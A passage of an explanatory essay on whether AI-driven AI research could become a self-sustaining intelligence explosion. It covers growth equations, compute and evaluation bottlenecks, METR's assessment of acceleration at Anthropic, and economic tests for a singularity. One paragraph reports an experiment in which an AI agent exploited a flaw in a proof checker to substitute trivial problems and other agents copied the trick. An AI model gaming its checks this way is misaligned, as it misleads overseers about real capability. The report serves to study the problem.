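Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If AI does 90% of research 100 times as fast, the whole process is only 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the whole process would be only 10 times as fast. If AI's share were 99%, the limit would be 100 times.

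Amdahl's law assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice, a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human judgement by having AI do more of something else, such as running many versions of an experiment. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. When σ is below 1, the limit in Tadepalli's model is:

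Greatest possible speed-up = (1 − p)^(−1/(1−σ))

With p at 90%, this gives 10 if σ is zero, the same as Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an earlier model of AI automation, it gives about 370. The last few human tasks could therefore be a severe limit or a mild one, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

The share of tasks that AI can do is also rising. Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs both this share and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold up research. If only the share improves, the same number of AI researchers, running on a fixed supply of chips, has to do more and more tasks.

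To estimate the share, he assumes that a model can do every research task up to the length of its METR time horizon. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work people still do. On his central estimates, the share of tasks is rising more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency is improving barely fast enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges he drew from only reflect how far published estimates disagree.

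His method probably overestimates automation, because choosing which experiment to run may take an expert only a few minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were better at engineering than at research judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues measure how much a more capable model adds to research as a whole, which avoids having to guess which tasks AI can do. Their scale for ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They estimate that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research input by more than 15%. Their rough figure for recent models is 9%, although they think it is rising. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model but thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

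### Computation for experiments

AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu combine research computation K and intellectual work L, whether by people or by AI, in this formula:

F(K, L) = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is total research input, γ is the weight given to computation, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between computation and work. Suppose the weights are equal, the chips are fixed and work rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, research input rises about 30-fold, because better planning and analysis can replace many experiments. If σ is 0.5, research input doesn't quite double, and even unlimited work couldn't more than double it.

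When σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed chips still depends on whether r exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, the chips cap research input, so an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

In the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the share of research input that comes from intellectual work has to exceed 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a share of 0.7, based on the proportion of American research spending that goes to labour, so r would have to be above 1.43. But AI research uses an unusually large amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With a share of one third, r would have to be above 3, which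 is higher than any central estimate in the table.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, a value at which limited computation would not prevent an explosion. But testing an idea at full size takes more computation as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this by counting experiments relative to the size of the leading models, they got σ = −0.10. In their model σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make explosive growth with a fixed supply of chips practically impossible.

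The data are too poor to choose between these results. They consist of 27 yearly observations, with some wages estimated from job advertisements. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training its models, which implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the real one had stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

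Better researchers might also need fewer or smaller experiments. If AI systems kept getting better at predicting from small tests how a method would work at full size, they could evaluate more methods with a fixed supply of chips. However, some improvements may help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that recent gains in efficiency have been much larger for large models than for small ones. In that case, AI researchers on fixed hardware might discover excellent methods that they couldn't fully use. But developers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to keep building larger ones, and they might look for different methods if their supply of chips stopped growing.

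### Research that gets harder

The growth equation uses β to account for ideas getting harder to find, but it assumes that the difficulty increases at a constant rate. Some past gains can't be repeated. For example, developers can remove duplicated web pages from their training data only once, and can correct a badly chosen ratio of data to parameters only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla. If such one-time gains make up much of past progress, r will be lower in the future than it was in the past.

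A loop could also start to accelerate and then stall. Suppose a model's computation is divided equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total efficiency doesn't quite double, because the other process takes as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. In another of their examples, a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, so AI can at most double the program's speed, however good at programming it becomes.

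Computer hardware shows how quickly research can get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, whereas training more human researchers takes years. They also calculate that growth in effective compute would allow the same increase at no extra cost after little more than a year, but that growth includes spending on new chips. With only a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, the increase would take about 2.6 years, and research would keep getting harder afterwards.

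### Judging abilities beyond the human level

Recursive improvement also needs a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. AlphaZero could use the result of each game, but general intelligence has no equivalent measure. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. Developers need tests that cover general ability, give frequent numerical feedback and still work when no person can do the task or judge the answer. Without such tests, improvement may stop once systems get top scores on the available ones.

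The loop may also continue in the wrong direction, because a system under pressure to improve its score can find ways to raise it without becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly copied the trick. Some agents tried to report the cheating and organised a boycott, but had no power to stop it.

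One remedy is to set AI systems against one another, so that the tests get harder as the systems improve. Another is to judge them by open-ended achievements such as scientific discoveries, but these are rare and take time to confirm, which would slow the loop. Genewein and colleagues also think AI could help detect cheating if it had the authority to alert people or punish the cheats. None of these methods has yet solved the problem for general ability.

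Software efficiency is easier to score, because a program can measure how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of prediction error. AI research could therefore accelerate where progress can be measured, while harder abilities, such as judging which questions are worth asking, improve at their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near future. A narrow acceleration would satisfy the growth equation without producing general intelligence, unless one of the discoveries was a much better way of learning.

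### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good reasons to expect self-improving machines to become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond people. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that growth eventually runs short of physical resources. Finally, enormous increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, playing strength has risen at a fairly steady rate while hardware speed has grown exponentially.

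Rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out the explosion, because r can exceed 1 even when β is large, as long as λ is larger. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if r is below 1, and the published estimates don't settle whether it is. Some bottlenecks are shortages of skilled people, which AI could relieve. Genewein and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make almost no difference.

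The argument from small gains in performance depends partly on the scale used to measure ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so exponential growth in compute brings only steady gains. But each of those points might double the amount of research a model can do, or hardly change it. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive does not depend on the scale, because it depends only on how much a gain in efficiency adds to research.

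Thorstad is more convincing about how long the acceleration could last. The estimates of r use a few decades of data at most, and only a few years for language models. Even a correct estimate would be poor evidence of what r would be once software was a million times as efficient, since r might fall long before then.

Progress could still be extremely fast without continuing to accelerate. Suppose that automation suddenly multiplied research input by ten, with λ at 0.5 and k at −0.1. Growth would at first be about three times as fast, then slow each year. After ten years, efficiency would have increased about three-million-fold, compared with 59,000-fold if it had tripled every year. Even if Thorstad is right that no singularity is coming, people could still face a decade of change too fast to foresee.

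### Why growth would bend into an S-curve

The growth equation has no upper limit on efficiency and no minimum time for an experiment. In the earlier example with k at 0.1, efficiency doubles every 27 days by the end of the eighth year and every two and a half days by the end of the ninth. But training a large model takes weeks or months, and AI researchers have to wait for the results however fast they think. Genewein and colleagues point out that better chips take even longer, because factories have to make them. Efficiency would therefore stop following the equation before it reached infinity.

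Software efficiency must also have some ceiling, because a useful calculation can't take less than no computation at all. A simple way to include a ceiling M is to multiply the growth equation by the share of possible improvement that remains:

dA/dt = c′ · A^(1+k) · (1 − A/M)

While A is much smaller than M, the last term is close to 1 and growth accelerates almost as before. As A approaches M, the term falls towards zero and growth stops, producing an S-shaped curve. With k at 0.1, the growth rate peaks when efficiency is at only about 9% of the ceiling.

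The higher the ceiling on efficiency, the faster growth could become. If efficiency starts by tripling each year and can improve at most 1,000-fold, growth peaks at a rate equivalent to just under fivefold a year. If it can improve a millionfold, the peak is equivalent to about 23-fold a year. Nobody knows how far software can improve on fixed hardware, so even an accurate value of r wouldn't show which case is closer to the truth.

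## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

A self-accelerating loop would appear first inside the companies that build the leading models, because their researchers use new models before anyone else. For most of 2026, outsiders had to rely on what those companies chose to publish. Anthropic then let METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, study its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI was probably the main reason.

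### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. METR studied records of these models but didn't test them itself.

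Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They judged that range from all the evidence they saw. The benchmark scores alone gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

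METR hadn't expected this, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress has depended heavily on growing compute. The team thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

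Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

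His agreement is weak evidence, because Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. Fast progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a twofold speed-up due to AI would reach the threshold at which Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

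### What the capabilities index measures

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The index connects benchmarks by giving each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and choosing the values that best fit all the known results:

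Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model whose ability is 10 points higher scores 73%, and one 30 points higher scores 95%. Another 10 points of ability would add only about three percentage points to the score, so an easy benchmark is a poor way to compare two strong models. METR notes that models already score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

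Epoch AI's capability scale rates GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Anthropic's version of the scale (AECI) also includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which was therefore about 15 points a year.

The best public models don't show such a large change. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 to 15 a year since 2024. Public models lag behind internal ones, which may explain part of the difference. One reason METR gives that its estimate could be too high is that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, in which case some of its acceleration was a return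 to a more normal pace.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The published confidence interval also leaves out some important uncertainties. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Unlike metres, points on the index have no fixed size, so whether 10 points near the top represent as much progress as 10 points lower down depends on how the analyst assumes difficulty varies between tasks. Changing that assumption moved METR's estimate to values between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

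Part of the acceleration may also have been a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger than its predecessors, and dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the chart quite well. METR considered a jump with no lasting change in pace, but newer unreleased models made that less plausible. A company can also appear to be progressing faster just because it releases models more often, so one of Epoch AI's tests for acceleration fills in the gaps between record-setting models.

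The evidence is good that Anthropic's models were improving faster on measurable tasks in October 2026, but much weaker on whether they were improving 1.4 times or twice as fast.

### Compute, hiring and help from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR's data on this aren't public, but a rough calculation supports its conclusion. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's points are about the same size, getting an extra 14 points a year from compute alone would take an additional 8.6-fold increase every year. A company whose training compute had been growing fivefold a year would have to increase it about 43-fold a year instead. The chip industry couldn't have supplied enough chips for that for long.

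However, METR ruled out only faster growth in compute. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, and some of its research progress may have depended on that growth. The study therefore can't show how fast AI-assisted research would progress with a fixed supply of chips, the case the growth equation describes.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, everything else would be adding 0.2 times the old pace, so without AI the company would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted.

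The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so some experiments never happened, and that researchers now test many more ideas with AI's help.

In these examples, people still choose the experiments. METR found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

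### What employees say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it wouldn't imply 12-fold progress. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of a process 12 times as fast only doubles the speed of the whole:

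1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

The other 45% might be training runs, waiting for results, or deciding what to do next. So the poll and METR's estimate could both be right, but the poll is little help in measuring the company's progress.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now out of date, but the developers' mistake is a reason to distrust self-reports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistakes.

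METR (2026) had raised similar problems that month in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions made it weak evidence about risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up the research before fully automating it.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In its June 2026 essay on AI building itself, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

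Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that the eightfold increase was informative. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In one common type of model, for example, an eightfold increase in an input with a one-third share of production doubles total output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption fails if AI writes longer or less useful code than people did. More productive researchers also still have to share the company's chips, so doubling their output wouldn't necessarily double the company's progress.

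### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when the company must strengthen its safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as observed or expected overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

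In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used one of the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times.

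Estimates have risen since then. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at about 1.7, and METR's analysis raised that to 1.9 by including newer internal models. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. McCandlish promised another company report within weeks.

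Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording favours her reading, because it counts an expected acceleration and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. But the policy compares overall progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks against a period that may have been unusually slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

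Anthropic also publishes an index of who does its research. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). If the pace has doubled because of AI, much of the gain must come from Claude's help with work that people lead. This agrees with what researchers told METR.

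Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Seven months of ratings are little to extrapolate from, especially since the remaining work is likely to include the hardest decisions.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time, but OpenAI's claim doesn't establish how much faster its models are improving.

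### Why doubled progress is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A company could double its pace of research once by giving every researcher a good AI assistant, then stay at that pace or slow down as ideas got harder to find. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements at least as large, without growth in any other input.

Suppose that one unit of improvement lets AI contribute enough extra research to produce another f units. Those produce f² more, and so on:

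Total improvement = 1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f), when f is below 1

If f is 0.5, feedback doubles progress and then has no further effect. If f is 0.9, progress is ten times as fast, but it still depends on other inputs, such as new chips and more researchers. The sum grows without limit only when f reaches 1. If AI did all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, f reaching 1 would be the same condition as r, the returns to research, exceeding 1.

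Cunningham and colleagues estimate that recent models add 9% to research input for each extra point on the index, less than the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop. One point corresponds to about 17% more training compute, since 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase and 10^(1/15) is 1.17. Research input therefore has to grow about as fast as effective compute to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over 15 points, research input would grow 3.6-fold at 9% a point, but a self-sustaining loop would need 8.1-fold growth.

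Dividing 9 by 15 gives an f of about 0.6. Feedback of that strength would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast, but it would not sustain itself. Naam thought the loop had to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts f between 0.1 and 0.2 and the speed-up at only 1.1 to 1.25 times. METR's *Notes* lists a summary of the Cunningham paper dated 22 July, and Naam wrote in September, so neither estimate reflects METR's November findings.

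METR's figures can be converted in the same way. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in every case, although METR gave that share only for its overall view.

| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Implied value of f | Increase in f needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

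Naam's requirement fits only the low end of METR's range, while the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is close to the high end. METR's central figure lies between them and implies that feedback would have to become a little more than twice as strong to sustain itself. If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, Naam looks too sceptical, but the loop would not be self-sustaining even at METR's high estimate.

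The conversion could easily understate the feedback because it assumes that each improvement has already had its full effect on later research. A model that finished training in October had little time to affect its successors. The value of f could also rise as models improve, and METR reports evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again.

In a self-sustaining loop, the pace of progress would keep rising. If the next two years' worth of progress at the old pace took six months, the following two years' worth took three, and each later round took half as long as the one before, all the rounds would fit within a year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's data contain only one clear change of pace, in October 2025, which isn't enough to tell whether the pace will double a second time, or whether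 that doubling would take half as long.

METR found no sign that shortages of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR's understanding of them changed several times during the study, so METR isn't confident in this assessment. Even without a bottleneck, progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate.

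### Whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research

Patel expects the rapid gains in mathematics to reach AI development next, and he doubts that AI must first learn to ask powerful questions. Much AI research, like mathematics, produces results that a program can check, such as a model's prediction error or how long code takes to run. If Patel is right, AI could take over a large part of AI research before it develops the judgement of a leading scientist.

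Testing an idea in AI research usually takes more compute than checking a proof. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they could pursue their ideas by reasoning alone. If 10,000 agents each proposed a new training method, testing each method with 1% of a full training run's compute would take as much compute as 100 full runs. Developers would have to run much smaller tests or discard most of the ideas untested. Either way, they would have to judge which ideas would work at full scale, which a proof checker can't do.

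A good experimental result is also less conclusive than a valid proof. A training method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, whereas a statement that Lean has correctly verified stays true. A higher benchmark score may come from learning the test's format or finding a fault in the scoring program. METR's estimate has a related weakness, since the index mainly measures checkable tasks and models could be improving more slowly at other work.

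So far, AI has done less by itself in AI research than in mathematics. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July completed the engineering, but their research results didn't satisfy the people who had posed the questions. METR found in October that fully autonomous work still made no highly significant contribution to the most important parts of Anthropic's training. A few weeks later, Claude made important contributions to the Riemann proof, though it had a human partner there too.

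That isn't a strong reason to expect the difference to last. AI's record in mathematics changed within a year, and its record in AI research could change as quickly, especially in tasks whose results can be tested reliably with little computation, such as making training code run faster or finding errors in experiments. Patel's argument is most convincing for those tasks. It is weaker for choosing which large experiments to run, because each one requires a great deal of computation and may take months.

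## From faster AI research to a singularity in the wider world

If AI research became self-sustaining, its direct product would be better software. But Vinge expected a future that people could no longer foresee, and Kurzweil expected technology to transform human life. Better software would have such effects only if it also helped the world make physical things and put inventions to use faster.

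In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of runaway growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. They read Kurzweil as predicting the first and Vinge as apparently predicting the second.

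### What has to speed up besides software

Engineers design chips on computers, so AI could greatly speed up chip design. But making an advanced chip takes about three months and hundreds of steps, and a new chip factory takes several years to build. Expanding the energy supply can take even longer. An American transmission line takes a decade to build, and much of that time is spent getting permits and reaching agreements with landowners.

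Some laboratory and building work has a minimum duration. A model might identify a promising drug in an afternoon, but testing whether it prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. AI could still save a lot of time, because scientists and builders often wait for materials, approvals or one another, and good simulations could replace some experiments.

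Then people have to adopt the result. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how its doctors work. AI can help with all of this, but it can't make patients, insurers and regulators agree.

Aghion and colleagues separate cognitive tasks from physical ones. In their example, an AI improves its own ability at cognitive tasks until that ability becomes infinite. Total output doesn't become infinite as well if production also needs physical tasks, and they consider it uncontroversial that it does. Output explodes only if the AI also finds ways to keep raising productivity at physical tasks. A ceiling on that productivity would prevent an economic explosion even if intelligence exploded.

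### How the remaining tasks limit growth

The general version of their model treats the economy as a large number of tasks. People do some of them, and capital, meaning machines and software, does the rest:

Y = A · [β·(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

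Suppose people do every task at first, so output is A·L. Machines then take over 90% of the tasks and become so plentiful that those tasks are free. When ρ is negative, the machines' term in the formula shrinks to zero, and the remaining 10% of tasks determine output. The gain depends on σ and on whether workers can move into the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if all workers move to the remaining tasks | Output if workers can't move |
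|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 times as much | No change |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

A hundredfold gain would happen only once. Afterwards, growth would depend on how fast people improved the remaining 10% of tasks. Spending would also shift to those tasks, because the others would cost nothing. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as the cost disease, in the 1960s. Farming, for example, became so productive that it now makes up a very small share of rich economies, and further improvements in it add little to their growth.

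A limited gain could still look like a singularity while it lasted. A hundredfold increase spread over 20 years is growth of 26% a year. Coey (2025) also warns against using the cost disease to dismiss AI, since overall growth can be slow even as broad sectors change radically and living standards rise substantially.

Growth has no such limit in the model if machines can do everything. If they do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving, the result is a Type I explosion. If they also do all the research, and earlier ideas make later ones easier to find, this leads to a Type II explosion. When σ is exactly 1, a Type II explosion can happen even if machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided ideas raise output strongly enough. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, found a mistake in the published proof of this last result and supplied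 a correct proof.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how output could become infinite even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In its model, data accumulates without wearing out and keeps making machines more productive. Eventually, their ability to replace people within each task matters more than the difficulty of substituting one task for another. The disagreement is therefore about whether there will always be an essential task that machines can't do, or can't do much faster.

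### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that would appear in economic statistics before a singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in under four years. He starts from a model in which information technology can easily replace labour. In his simulation, σ is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, as the economy relies more and more on capital, its fastest-improving input.

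He derived seven tests from this reasoning and applied them to American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2014.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative: shifts in spending slightly slowed growth |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Negative: averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with a slight decline |
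| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Positive: rose nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Negative: fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% |
| Capital relative to output | Rises rapidly | Negative: fell slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Approaches 100% | Positive: intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 |
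| Wage growth | Rises | Negative: 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% |

Only two of the seven tests were positive, and extrapolating those two put the singularity about a century or more away. Nordhaus replaced some of the tests in the version he published in 2021, but again only the same two were positive.

The tests are good evidence that computers hadn't set off an explosion by the early 2010s. They are weaker evidence about later AI, because they extrapolate from decades when machines couldn't do most office work. They also test only one route, Nordhaus's model, in which growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out. An intelligence explosion would suddenly increase the rate of innovation, which might give much less warning.

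The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* later repeated Nordhaus's analysis with 12 indicators, three of them from his original set. In the 1 July 2026 update, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business capital, are less striking than they seem. The lab compares recent values with a range based on the 2010 level, so a series can get a strong result just by continuing an old upward trend, as both of these did. The results for output and productivity growth were neutral.

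The lab also measures the share of spending on a product that pays for capital anywhere in its supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that chip making is becoming less dependent on people.

One of Nordhaus's negative results may have come from a poor test. The lab dropped that test, the ratio of capital to output, because AI might let each unit of capital produce more, which would lower the ratio. Nachtrieb (2026) looks for such a gain in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*. He argues that electricity, computers and the internet made capital cheaper without making each dollar of it more productive. He calculates that growth would nearly double within about 13 years if new capital became 1% more productive each year, but he finds no sign of this in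 75 years of American accounts.

### What the long-run record shows

People who expect explosive growth usually start with evidence from long before 1949. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history, larger populations grew faster because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop can produce hyperbolic growth.

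Kremer compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which together had the most land and people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. This order fits his theory, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in their useful plants and animals.

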